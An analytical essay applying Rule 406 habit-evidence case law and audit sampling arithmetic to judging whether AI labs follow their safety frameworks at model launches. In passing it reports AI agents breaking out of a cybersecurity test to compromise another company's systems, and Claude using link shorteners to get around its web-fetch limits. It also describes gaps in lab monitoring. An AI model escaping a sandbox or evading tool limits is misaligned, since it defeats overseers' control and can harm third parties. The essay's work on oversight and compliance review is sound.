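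Even a large number of examples may not be enough if the court doesn't know the total they came from. The sergeant in *United States v. Newman*, the case about the handcuffed prisoner, would have testified that he had seen 75 to 100 prisoners handcuffed to the cell bars and never to the first bar. But as Ginsberg and Mundy recount, nobody estimated how many times officers had handcuffed prisoners there in all, and the appeals court agreed that the trial judge could exclude the testimony. They also describe *United States v. Heard* (2013), in which an accountant wanted two clients to testify that he had always filed their payroll taxes on time. The court upheld the judge's refusal because it did not know how many clients he had.

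In *United States v. Arredondo* (2003), which Ginsberg and Mundy also discuss, the court did admit a lawyer's testimony about his usual practice. A convicted man claimed that the lawyer had never told him about two favourable plea offers. The lawyer couldn't remember, but he testified that he always passed on such offers. He had represented only between five and fifteen federal clients by then. In *State v. Tappe* (2000), the court also admitted a North Carolina officer's testimony about the procedure he customarily followed for breath tests. He no longer remembered the test at issue, which was ten years old, and the police had destroyed the notes, but he estimated that he had given about a thousand tests.

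The lawyer knew of far fewer occasions than the sergeant, but he had been present at all of them. When he says "always", he knows both how many occasions there were and how many times the practice was followed. The sergeant could speak only for what he happened to see, and nobody knew how much he had missed. A release manager who has handled every launch at a lab has the same advantage as the lawyer.

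### When nobody knows the total

Courts disagree about what to do when no one can supply the total. In the Tenth Circuit's *Perrin v. Anderson* (1986), two Oklahoma highway patrol officers went to Terry Perrin's home to ask about a minor car accident. A fight broke out, and one officer shot and killed him. The officers said Perrin had attacked first. To support them, four other officers described at least five earlier occasions when he had reacted violently to police.

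The Tenth Circuit acknowledged that five violent encounters with police would ordinarily be too few to prove a habit, but upheld the decision to admit them. The defence had offered testimony from eight officers, but the judge allowed only four, to avoid prejudicing the jury. Perrin's estate had also produced no evidence of any peaceful encounter between him and the police.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Weil v. Seltzer* (1989). Martin Weil died at 54 after more than twenty years of treatment by an allergist, Alvin Seltzer, who had prescribed him steroids while letting him believe they were antihistamines. Weil's estate contacted eight of Seltzer's former patients and learned that he had done the same to all of them. Five testified, and the jury awarded just over $4 million.

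The D.C. Circuit threw out the judgment. None of the five patients had ever watched Seltzer treat anyone else, so none could say what he did with allergy patients in general. The estate argued that Seltzer's side had not contradicted their testimony, even though it was the side with access to evidence about his other patients. The court replied that the party relying on a habit must prove it, and cited *Perrin* as a contrasting decision.

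This seems right as a general rule, because otherwise a party could prove a habit from any handful of bad incidents whenever the other side kept poor records. But the result was harsh for Weil's estate. Seltzer had bought more than 1.7 million steroid tablets between 1980 and 1984, or over 900 a day, and investigators had found steroids in boxes and bottles bearing the names of other medicines. The purchases don't show what he told each patient, but they make it hard to believe that the five were exceptions. How the estate chose the eight patients also matters. If it picked them from a list at random, eight out of eight is striking, but if it looked for people with Weil's symptoms, it would have found steroid users regardless of how Seltzer treated his other patients.

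An AI lab that says it always tests before launch has to prove a routine, and because it holds the list of launches, it has no excuse for leaving out the total. A watchdog group that says the lab habitually skips tests has the same problem as Weil's estate, since only the lab can supply the total needed to complete the proof. A reviewer with access to the lab's deployment records can get that number for both.

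### How alike the occasions must be

A party can know how many times something happened, and out of how many occasions, and still fail because the incidents were too different from each other. In the Fifth Circuit's *Jones v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1992), a train hit a pickup truck at a crossing in Texas. A passenger in the truck wanted to tell the jury that the train's engineer had committed nine safety violations in a 29-year career, including speeding, incomplete braking, running without headlights and failing to identify himself properly on the radio. The court thought that nine such incidents in so long a career were not much evidence even that he was generally careless, and said they "can hardly be characterized as a habit". Nine failures to sound the whistle at that crossing would have been stronger evidence of a habit, especially if he had driven through it only ten times.

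The Seventh Circuit made the same point about Simplex's defective goods, which it said "could take an endless variety of forms". It contrasted them with acts that courts had found to be habits, such as a dentist regularly warning patients about the risks of having a molar removed and a seller collecting eggs in a way that affected how many hatched. The dentist and the seller could each repeat the act almost exactly.

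A dispute over Medicare billing shows how easily this problem can arise with a written procedure. Four nurse anaesthetists accused George Washington University of claiming payment for anaesthesia services that did not meet a federal regulation. The regulation had seven steps, including monitoring the anaesthetic at frequent intervals and staying on hand for emergencies (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2008). According to Quimbee's *United States ex rel. El-Amin v. George Washington University*, a summary for law students, the nurses argued that doctors' failure to perform one or more of the steps was a routine practice. The university replied that what its doctors did varied with the type of anaesthesia and the patient's condition.

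The nurses' argument has a weakness even without that reply, because it groups different lapses together. A doctor who neglects monitoring on Monday and aftercare on Tuesday has missed "one or more" steps on both days but has not repeated either lapse. If a lab's framework has seven steps before launch, a reviewer should count lapses at each step separately, or she may mistake occasional lapses at different steps for one bad routine.

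The occasions can differ in some respects. Cajun's loads came from different yards, but that didn't matter because its witnesses agreed that the loading was the same. Some occasions can also come after the disputed event. Weeks describes a North Carolina case against a Sam's Wholesale Club, in which an employee could testify about how staff loaded trailers during the 18 months after the plaintiff's injury. Launches after a disputed one can therefore help show a lab's practice, provided the lab hasn't changed its procedure because of the dispute.

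How closely the routine fits the disputed moment also matters, which helps explain why courts treat drinking so differently from case to case. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Loughan v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Company* (1985), John Loughan, a tyre mechanic, was fitting a wheel assembly when part of it flew off and hit him in the head. Firestone wanted to show that he drank at work. Loughan admitted drinking during the working day, and a former employer had fired him for it. His supervisor said that he routinely carried a cooler of beer on his truck and normally had something to drink early in the morning, but nobody counted the days on which he drank. The supervisor also said that on the day of the accident there was no cooler in the truck and Loughan had not been drinking since he reported for work.

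The trial judge admitted all of this evidence, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed "on a close call". Reyes's convictions came from four separate nights, while Firestone's witnesses described what Loughan did on an ordinary working day, and he was hurt at work. The jury could weigh the supervisor's account of the day of the injury against the evidence of habit.

### Whether the rulings are consistent

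| Case | Evidence offered | Total occasions | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobil* | Over 3,400 truckloads | Not stated | Judge should have considered it |
| *Tappe* | One officer's practice in about 1,000 tests | About 1,000 | Allowed |
| *Arredondo* | One lawyer's practice with 5 to 15 clients | 5 to 15 | Allowed |
| *Perrin* | At least 5 violent incidents | Unknown, but no peaceful encounter shown | Allowed |
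| *Loughan* | No count; three witnesses covering several years | Unknown | Allowed |
| *Newman* | 75 to 100 prisoners | Unknown | Refused |
| *Jones* | 9 assorted violations in 29 years | Unknown | Refused |
| *Weil* | 5 patients | Unknown | Refused |
| *Reyes* | 4 convictions in three and a half years | Unknown | Refused |
| *Heard* | 2 clients | Unknown | Refused |
| *Simplex* | "Numerous" bad contracts, no count | Hundreds | Refused |
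| *G.M. Brod* | One witness's experience | Thousands | Refused |
| *West* | Some deficient transactions | Thousands | Refused |

No minimum number of occasions separates the evidence that succeeded from the evidence that failed. Five incidents were enough in *Perrin*, but five patients were too few in *Weil*, and a sergeant with at least 75 examples did worse than a lawyer with at most fifteen.

Some of these rulings are less inconsistent than they look. An appeals court normally overturns a trial judge's decision about evidence only if the judge has abused a broad discretion, so it can uphold opposite decisions on similar facts. *Loughan* and *Newman* show only that the trial judges' decisions were within bounds. The reversals are more informative. *Reyes*, *Weil* and *G.M. Brod* involved evidence that no judge should have admitted as proof of a habit, and in *Mobil* the judge wrongly disregarded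 the evidence because of a mistake about the law.

Courts also disagree about what a habit is. Weeks distinguishes a psychological theory, under which only more or less automatic behaviour counts, from a probability theory, under which deliberate conduct also counts if it is regular enough. The D.C. Circuit took the psychological view in *Weil*, describing habit as "nonvolitional". Perrin's attacks on police officers are hard to call reflexive, so *Perrin* makes sense only on the probability view, which Weeks considers the modern one.

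The probability theory fits organisations much better than the psychological theory does. In *Mobil*, the Fifth Circuit relied on McCormick's observation that a business needs regularity and may punish employees who depart from its procedures. Nobody in the case suggested that Cajun's workers loaded limestone by reflex. An AI lab's launch review is deliberate from start to finish, so it could hardly be a habit under the psychological theory.

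Scholars have been harder on the courts. Schroeder, writing mainly about Illinois, complained that meaningful analysis of the law was "almost impossible" without agreed definitions. He cites a suggestion by Charles Wright and Kenneth Graham, in their treatise on federal practice, that some courts deliberately left the terms undefined so that judges could admit or reject evidence by calling it "habit" or "character" without revealing their real reasons. Ginsberg and Mundy begin their article by citing another treatise, which attributes much of the confusion to courts' failure to stick to one definition.

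The critics can point to *United States v. Serrata*, a 2005 decision from the same appeals court as *Perrin*. Two prison guards on trial for assaulting an inmate wanted to show that he habitually refused to let officers handcuff him. The court rejected this as character evidence presented as habit. Yet resisting handcuffs is, if anything, a narrower description than reacting violently to the police. It is not obvious why a jury could hear about Perrin's past but not the inmate's, unless the evidence against Perrin was much stronger.

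In the courts' defence, judges weigh how specific the conduct is as well as how often it happened. In *United States v. Angwin* (2001), which Ginsberg and Mundy describe, the Ninth Circuit explicitly considered how reflexive and specific the conduct was and how many examples there were. On this view, a narrow act needs fewer repetitions than a broad tendency because the examples can differ in fewer ways. That accounts well for *Jones* and *Simplex*, where the lapses had little in common. It also fits a New Jersey decision, cited by Weeks, that admitted evidence that a driver got drunk every weekend at one particular bar.

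Specificity can't make up for a very small number of occasions, however. In *United States v. Pinto*, which *Rule 406* uses as an example, police found the defendant asleep in the house of a woman who accused him of breaking in and raping her. He wanted to show that he had a habit of wandering drunk into strangers' homes and falling asleep. This habit was very specific, but he had done it only four times in eight years, and the court excluded the evidence.

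The defence is weakest for *Weil*. Giving allergy patients steroids under the name of antihistamines is as specific as any conduct in the table, and the number of instances was the same as in *Perrin*. The courts disagreed about who must supply the total number of occasions and whether deliberate conduct can be a habit, so weighing specificity against number would not reconcile the two decisions.

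A judge has to admit or exclude evidence, but a reviewer of an AI lab can publish how many launches there were, how many followed the procedure, and how she decided which launches were alike. Readers can then work out whether the lab has a routine under either Schroeder's strict view or Weeks's looser one.

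## What a handful of occasions can show

If a lab publishes a tally, readers still have to decide what a small one means. The mailroom clerk emptied the tray about 1,500 times in six years, while an AI lab might launch a dozen models in a year and go much longer without one that crosses its most serious danger threshold. A perfect record is therefore much stronger evidence in the mailroom than at the lab.

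### How often each procedure comes up

A lab's procedures fall roughly into three classes:

| Frequency | Typical procedures | Occasions in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Approving access to a model's weights, reviewing changes to code, handling security alerts | Hundreds or thousands |
| Each release | Running evaluations, signing off the launch, publishing a system card | Perhaps a dozen |
| Rare | Responding when a model crosses a danger threshold, halting training or a release | Usually none |

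A few procedures fall in between. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company publishes risk reports every three to six months, so it has two to four occasions a year to publish one on time.

The daily procedures most resemble the mailroom's. Under one described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an automated monitor pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That gives a reviewer a trigger, a required response and a deadline to check, and the paging system should supply the record. OpenAI describes this as its current implementation, so it could change the rule at any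 time, but a monitor that often raises alerts would soon produce enough of them to count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) likewise covers code review and the monitoring of its AI model, Claude, when staff use it internally.

### One lab's launches

Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, so outsiders can count its releases. It made twelve between February and 7 October 2026, in three rough groups of four. The first group began in February with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and another for Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic lists in its documentation. In April the company published a card for Mythos Preview and released Opus 4.7. *Anthropic's large language models*, an outside list on systems-analysis.ru, dates the Opus 4.7 release to 16 April.

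The second group ran from 28 May to 24 July, with cards for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The third began on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 followed that month, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) announced Haiku 5.5 on 7 October.

Those twelve cards cover fourteen models, because each Fable model shares a card with a Mythos model. A shared card is one occasion for the duty to publish a card, but it may be two for a test that staff should run on every model. Counting only new cards would also miss two releases, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because OpenAI added them to the existing Astra card as an appendix on 22 September.

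Some clauses also don't apply at every launch. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety work, Anthropic (2026) reports that none of the three 5.5 models reached the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy. Those launches gave Anthropic three occasions to assess a model against the thresholds, but no occasion to do what it promises to do once a model crosses one.

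### The first Critical rating

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and GPT-6 Astra is the first model it has rated Critical for cybersecurity. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues.

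In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. It said it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and had extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

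On 18 August many Astra workloads were still paused, as was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, after its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient.

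It is hard to say from this whether OpenAI followed the clause. OpenAI slowed down and paused some work, which isn't a halt, but the framework requires a halt only until the standards exist. OpenAI could argue that it had specified them by 7 August, when it listed the stricter controls. Its post of 18 August suggests that it had defined its new requirements over several weeks and was still putting them into practice. If any work on Astra went ahead after the conclusion of 6 August and before the standards were settled, OpenAI departed from the clause. A dated copy of the standards and the logs of what was running that week would show whether it did. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting when it only suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold.

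The most striking step was a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's most advanced training, but the company attributes it to a separate incident in July. Its AI agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pause therefore doesn't count as a second occasion for the Critical clause. A reviewer who resolved every doubt in OpenAI's favour would count one occasion and no departures.

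### What a clean record rules out

The value of a clean record depends on how easily a careless lab could have produced it by luck. Let p be the underlying departure rate, the share of occasions on which staff would fail to do what a clause requires if the lab carried on in the same way indefinitely. The chance that they comply on any one occasion is 1 − p. If the occasions are independent, the chance that they comply on all n occasions is (1 − p)^n.

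Statisticians commonly set aside any value of p that would have made the observed record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that survives is the one for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, and rearranging gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the upper bound on the departure rate at 95 per cent confidence:

| Occasions, all clean | Departure rate could be as high as | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
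| 1 | 95% | Models that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity |
| 3 | 63% | |
| 10 | 26% | |
| 12 | 22% | Anthropic's launches to 7 October |
| 29 | 10% | |
| 59 | 5% | |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | The clerk's six years |
| 3,400 | 0.09% | Roughly the truckloads in *Mobil* |

For about 30 or more occasions, dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer. Auditors use the same calculation. McGraw Hill reproduces a table from the audit sampling guide of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), in which 125 items with no departures give an upper limit of 2.4 per cent, 200 give 1.5 and 500 give 0.6. The table also covers samples with departures, and one departure among 200 items raises the limit from 1.5 to 2.4 per cent. One departure matters much more in a small group, and across twelve launches it would raise the limit from 22 to 34 per cent.

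These figures are upper limits on the departure rate, not estimates of it. A lab that never misses a step would have three clean launches, but a fairly careless lab could have them too. If staff skipped a test at one launch in ten, the lab would still have a 73 per cent chance of getting through three launches without a departure, and a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten. But 59 alerts handled on time would put the departure rate below about 5 per cent, and a busy security team might handle that many in a month.

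The 95 per cent also describes how reliable the method is over repeated use, not the chance that this lab's rate is below the bound. To calculate that chance, a reviewer has to include what she believed about the rate beforehand. If she began by thinking every departure rate from zero to 100 per cent equally likely, then after three clean launches she should be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 53 per cent. If she began with a high opinion of the lab, she would arrive at a much lower figure. But with only three launches, that figure depends mostly on her starting opinion, so she has come close to relying on the lab's character.

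### Three omissions in three releases

The same reasoning applies to departures from a procedure. On the strictest reading of the missing risk tiers that Forlini reported, OpenAI departed from its governance framework at three releases out of three. If the company omitted tiers at a rate p, the chance of three omissions in a row would be p × p × p. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.37, so the omission rate is at least 37 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Three omissions therefore can't rule out that the company publishes its tiers more often than not, even though the simplest estimate of the omission rate is 100 per cent.

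Even a lower limit of 37 per cent may be too high, because OpenAI made the first two releases only 13 days apart and they covered the same three models. If they count as one occasion, there are two omissions in two occasions, and the lower limit falls to 22 per cent.

These omissions may also come from a single decision, which a rate would not describe well. Whether a lab skips a test in a busy week is partly a matter of chance, but leaving the same heading out of every card looks like a decision about format. If somebody at OpenAI decided in May that the cards would cover only the Preparedness categories, the company made one choice and applied it three times. An email recording that choice would be better evidence of a routine than three more cards.

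### Checking some launches or all of them

Suppose a lab has had twelve launches in a year and a reviewer has time to examine six. She picks them at random and finds nothing wrong. If there were departures at two of the twelve, she would have missed both only if both were among the six she didn't examine. The chance of that is 6 in 12 for the first multiplied by 5 in 11 for the second, or 23 per cent. She would miss a single departure half the time. By the usual 5 per cent standard, she can rule out four or more departures but not three, which would be a quarter of the launches.

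This assumes that the reviewer chose the six. If the lab chose them, the calculation is worthless.

If she examines all twelve launches and finds no violations, she needs no formula, because there is no sampling error. As long as the records are sound, the lab complied at every launch in the period. That answers a regulator's question about whether the company broke its framework that year. Checking every launch is practical when there are so few, whereas nobody would check 3,400 truckloads one by one.

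Even a complete count of past launches is only a sample of how the lab behaves. If the dispute concerns a thirteenth launch with missing records, or the question is what will happen at the next one, the reviewer has only twelve clean launches and an upper limit of 22 per cent on the failure rate. Anyone who relies on Rule 406 is in the same position.

### Why twelve launches may be worth only five

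All of these limits assume that occasions are independent, so that a departure at one launch does not make a departure at the next more likely. At an AI lab this is often false. Models that a lab launches within a few weeks of each other tend to share staff, testing software and a deadline, and sometimes test results. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 did not cross its higher autonomy threshold partly because the more capable Opus 5.5 had not. For Haiku 5.5, it relied on results from stronger models and used only automated tests for biological and chemical risk, without human experts or participants. That is a sensible way to treat a less capable model, but if the tests on Opus 5.5 were faulty, the fault would carry over to the other two assessments, so a reviewer could not count the three as independent.

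Statisticians measure this kind of dependence as a correlation between occasions in the same cluster. A correlation of zero means the occasions are independent, and one means they always turn out alike. Suppose staff skip a step at one launch in ten overall and the correlation is 0.5. If they skip it at one launch, the chance that they skip it at another in the same cluster is 55 per cent instead of 10.

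The equivalent number of independent occasions is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r is the correlation. For twelve launches in clusters of four with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, which gives 4.8. The twelve launches therefore provide about as much information as five independent ones, and the upper limit on the departure rate after a clean record rises from 22 to about 45 per cent. With a correlation of one, they would provide only as much as three. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation at any lab, and it probably differs from step to step. Publishing the card late might be an isolated slip, while a broken testing tool would affect every launch until somebody noticed.

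Conditions also change between clusters. Anthropic's August risk report describes changes to its policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Launches before and after those changes fall under slightly different procedures. As part of its new safeguards for Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, so its earlier launches don't count as occasions for that step. Staff change as well, and three of OpenAI's safety researchers were gone by the middle of October.

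The commercial stakes may matter most. Publishing a system card costs a lab little, and holding back a small model for a week probably costs it less than delaying its flagship. Stopping a major training run costs far more. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running it. Staff who have never missed a cheap step might still balk at an expensive one. So a reviewer shouldn't count a dozen published cards and one pause in training as thirteen equivalent instances of a lab keeping its word.

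### How financial auditors manage with so few

Financial auditors face small numbers all the time, because many of the controls they test operate once a month or once a year. A control is a check built into a company's routine, such as a manager comparing the books with the bank statement at the end of each month. In a comment on Audit Assistant's *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?*, an auditor listed the sample sizes that their former practice had used. Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to auditors, gives similar figures as the usual guidance:

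| Control operates | Occasions in a year | The auditor's practice | Wolters Kluwer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 1 | Not given |
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 | Not given |
| Monthly | 12 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| Weekly | 52 | 10 | 8 |
| Daily | 250 | 20 to 40 | 30 |
| Several times a day | Over 250 | 25 to 60 | 30 |

Firms adjust these rules of thumb. Linford & Co, an audit firm that says its tables align with the AICPA's guide, also considers how significant the control is and how many failures would be acceptable.

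The figures for daily controls fit the earlier arithmetic quite well. Thirty clean items put the failure rate below about 10 per cent, and 60 put it below 5. The monthly figures are much weaker. A control that failed in six months out of twelve would still pass a test of two randomly chosen months 23 per cent of the time, so an auditor could not responsibly rely on that test alone.

Auditors also have other evidence. They interview staff, watch the control in operation, follow a transaction through the system from beginning to end, and sometimes repeat the check themselves. They also examine the accounts directly. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, distinguishes these tests of account balances from tests of controls. If the manager skipped the bank comparison in March, a direct test of the balance may still catch the resulting error.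 The nearest equivalent at a lab would be for an outsider to rerun a dangerous-capability test on the released model. That could show that the lab's published result was wrong, but not whether staff ran the original test before launch.

A reviewer with twelve launches has little reason to test only two of them, as the auditors would. Another commenter on the Audit Assistant page argued for testing all or nearly all transactions in a high-risk account with no effective controls, even if there were hundreds. A danger threshold carries more risk than a rental account, and there are far fewer launches to check.

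However, auditors' record-keeping is worth copying. A guide from the inspector general of the US housing department, HUD OIG (2011), requires auditors to record the purpose of the test, what counts as an exception, the population and the unit they sampled, the confidence level, the importance of what they tested, the sample size and the results. A reviewer who recorded these things for Anthropic's launches would have had to say whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 counted as one unit or two.

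The PCAOB also separates sampling risk, the chance that an unlucky sample misleads the auditor, from nonsampling risk, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion for any other reason. An auditor might, for example, examine the right document and miss what is wrong with it. The PCAOB thinks good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. That seems optimistic for a reviewer who sees only launch forms, since even someone who read every form from the Copenhagen operating theatre would have accepted the false ticks.

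Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, makes a related complaint about sampling. In its experience, large organisations with apparently strong controls often get "a case of the 'This one's' or 'This time's'", where someone makes an exception for a particular item. The company has an interest in saying that sampling isn't enough, but the complaint is plausible. xAI's explanation that its honesty threshold didn't apply to a coding model is this kind of exception, and a reviewer who examined half the launches could easily miss one.

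### When one case tells more than a count

There is a good argument that counting occasions misses the point, because close study of a single case may show how a procedure works or why it fails. That finding can apply to every occasion on which the same mechanism operates. Engineers, for example, investigate a single crash without waiting for more.

The Hugging Face incident supports this view. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that it had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. If a reviewer had spent the spring measuring how quickly staff answered alerts, she could have found a perfect record. She would have missed the gap however many alerts she checked, because unmonitored runs set off no alerts. One serious failure led OpenAI to widen its monitoring.

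A few cases can also change a general assessment. In August, Anthropic revised its estimate of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by behaving in unintended ways. It raised the estimate from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. One such case is enough to prove that the limits can be avoided, and engineers can use it to decide which other limits to check.

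A mechanism can be evidence of compliance too. If a lab's release software blocks any model without a signed file of test results, a reviewer who tries to deploy one without the file and fails learns more than she would from a dozen compliant launches. She would still need to know who can override the block and how often they have done so. Auditors use similar reasoning when they sample automated controls less often than manual ones, because software does the same thing every time unless somebody changes it.

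Close study is better at finding faults than at ruling them out, though, because one failure proves that a procedure can fail, while one success has many possible explanations. OpenAI may have held back work on Astra because its staff reliably follow the framework when a model may be Critical, or because its own agents had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier and everyone was still alarmed. Both explanations fit what OpenAI did in August 2026, but they lead to different expectations for a quiet year in which a competitor is about to launch a better model. The notes of the 6 August discussion might help to decide between the two explanations if they record whether anybody mentioned the clause.

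## From an established routine to one disputed decision

A dispute usually concerns an occasion that isn't among those counted to prove the routine, however careful the count. Even if the insurer proves its mailroom's routine, the factfinder (a jury, or a judge sitting without one) may infer that the notice went out on 3 March but doesn't have to. The customer can also accept the routine and attack the inference, for example by showing that the clerk was ill that day and a temp filled in. If the customer's lawyer has a photograph of the notice still in the tray on 4 March, six years of punctual posting would matter little.

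Prosecutors attacked the inference from habit to a single occasion in the Sabbath case, as Judge Bastian (1964) recounts in *Levin v. United States*. A union officer, James Landriscina, testified that he handed Milton Levin $25,000 in a Washington park at about five o'clock on Friday 13 February 1959, to fix another man's perjury trial. Levin, a lawyer, said he was at home in Queens by then, as he was every Friday. His wife agreed, and the only exception she mentioned was the Friday night he took her to hospital to give birth. The prosecution disputed where Levin was on that one Friday but did not dispute his habit, and the jury convicted him.

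The appeal depended partly on what the trial judge had told the jury about the habit. She had said that it was "not proof that the defendant is never elsewhere" at that time. Bastian took this as a harmless reminder that a habit isn't conclusive. Chief Judge Bazelon, dissenting, pointed out that she had left out the word "conclusive", and thought the jurors might have believed they had to ignore the habit altogether. Both judges agreed that a habit can be evidence without being conclusive.

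A habit also has to cover the time in dispute. Landriscina said he had paid Levin another $10,000 on the Thursday morning, though other testimony suggested Friday morning. Levin's habit of being home on Friday evenings was not evidence of where he was on either morning. Similarly, a lab's routine of testing models before launch is not evidence that it tests them during training.

### Deliberate choices

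Courts trust business routines because a business needs regularity to function and can punish staff who depart from it. If the clerk left the tray full for a week, customers would complain and her manager would ask why. So the inference that she followed the routine doesn't depend on her being careful.

The best-known objection to extending this trust, made in *Levin*, is that conduct based on choice is unlikely to be invariable. Bastian quoted a treatise by Charles Chamberlayne, who thought evidence of a habit was more persuasive the more automatic the habit was. By that standard, a committee's decision to release an AI model barely counts as a habit.

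Choice alone seems a poor reason for doubt, though. A friend of twelve years testified that she had never seen Levin away from home or riding in a car on a Friday evening, which is more regular than most people's automatic habits. People often keep a commitment reliably because they have thought about it. The better reason for doubt is that someone who chooses can respond to circumstances, and the circumstances may be different on the day in dispute. On an ordinary Friday, Levin gave up little by going home. On the prosecution's account, $25,000 was waiting for him in a park on this one, and his other Fridays reveal little about how he would have handled that. (Levin could fairly reply that nobody should assume the temptation, since he denied that there was any such payment.)

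So when a lab relies on a routine, whether staff had a new reason to depart from it on the disputed occasion matters more than whether they made a choice. Finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold may do the company no harm at one launch but delay its main product at the next.

### Deciding under competitive pressure

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives a first-hand account of such a reason. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the policy's third version, but he writes in his own name, not the company's. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, for weapons or for automated AI research, it would have needed much stronger protection against theft. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about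 as much. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those capabilities within two years.

He describes pressure to declare that the systems lacked the capabilities, and also pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He is a good witness to both because he worked on these assessments. His view that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls deserves less weight, because he is judging his own colleagues and shares responsibility for the result. He also had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, because he was arguing for a new one.

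Karnofsky also describes the pressures that make staff follow a policy, which are much like those that keep the mailroom punctual. Missing a public goal embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders and hurts people's performance reviews. He credits the old policy with getting busy teams across the company to work on defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give forbidden help. After Anthropic published a report on those defences, people considering a change to them often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update.

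Penalties for departing from a procedure work because management wants the procedure followed. A decision to halt a flagship model is different, since management makes the decision and bears the loss. The people who would normally punish a departure would benefit from it. Karnofsky writes that he doesn't believe any frontier company will slow down significantly, on its own, because of a policy of this kind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August 2026 counts somewhat against Karnofsky's prediction, but it lasted only weeks and came just after a very public failure.

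Anthropic did, however, resolve one real doubt in favour of caution. In May 2025 it activated stricter protections, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky says, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But ASL-3 was achievable and didn't require a pause, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if caution meant pausing.

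The long period of doubt makes compliance hard to check. When the evidence could reasonably support either answer, a reviewer can't tell from the answer alone whether the lab followed its procedure. The lab's routine can help her show that a review took place, but she needs documents from the disputed decision, especially early drafts, to find out whether staff judged the model honestly. An assessment that changed after somebody mentioned the launch date would be stronger evidence of whether they did than a dozen orderly reviews of other models.

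### Why an incident changes the odds

Disputes about whether staff followed a procedure usually arise because something has gone wrong, so staff are more likely to have departed from it on the disputed occasion than the lab's overall record suggests.

Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. Staff at a lab follow a monitoring procedure in 95 per cent of test runs. When they follow it, an incident occurs once in 1,000 runs. When they don't, an incident occurs once in 50. Over 100,000 runs, the results would be:

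| | Procedure followed | Procedure not followed | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of an incident | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | |
| Incidents | 95 | 100 | 195 |

The chance that staff followed the procedure is 95 per cent for a run picked at random, but 95 out of 195, or about 49 per cent, for a run picked because it led to an incident. Most civil cases require a party to show that its account is more likely than not. A lab with no other evidence would easily meet that standard for the random run but would just miss it for the run that led to an incident.

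The fall is so steep because the odds of compliance start at 19 to 1, and a departure makes an incident 20 times as likely. If staff followed the procedure 99 per cent of the time, the chance that they had followed it before an incident would be 83 per cent. If they followed it 95 per cent of the time but skipping it only doubled the risk, the chance would be 90 per cent. The better the procedure works, the more an incident suggests that somebody skipped it, which is awkward for a lab that says it followed its procedure.

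The same reasoning applies to the mailroom. Suppose the clerk forgets one letter in 1,000 and the postal service loses one in 1,000. If the customer is right that the notice never arrived, the odds that the clerk posted it are about even, despite her near-perfect record. The Tax Court therefore has good reason to insist on the mailing log. Rule 406 does not adjust for this, so the other side has to raise it.

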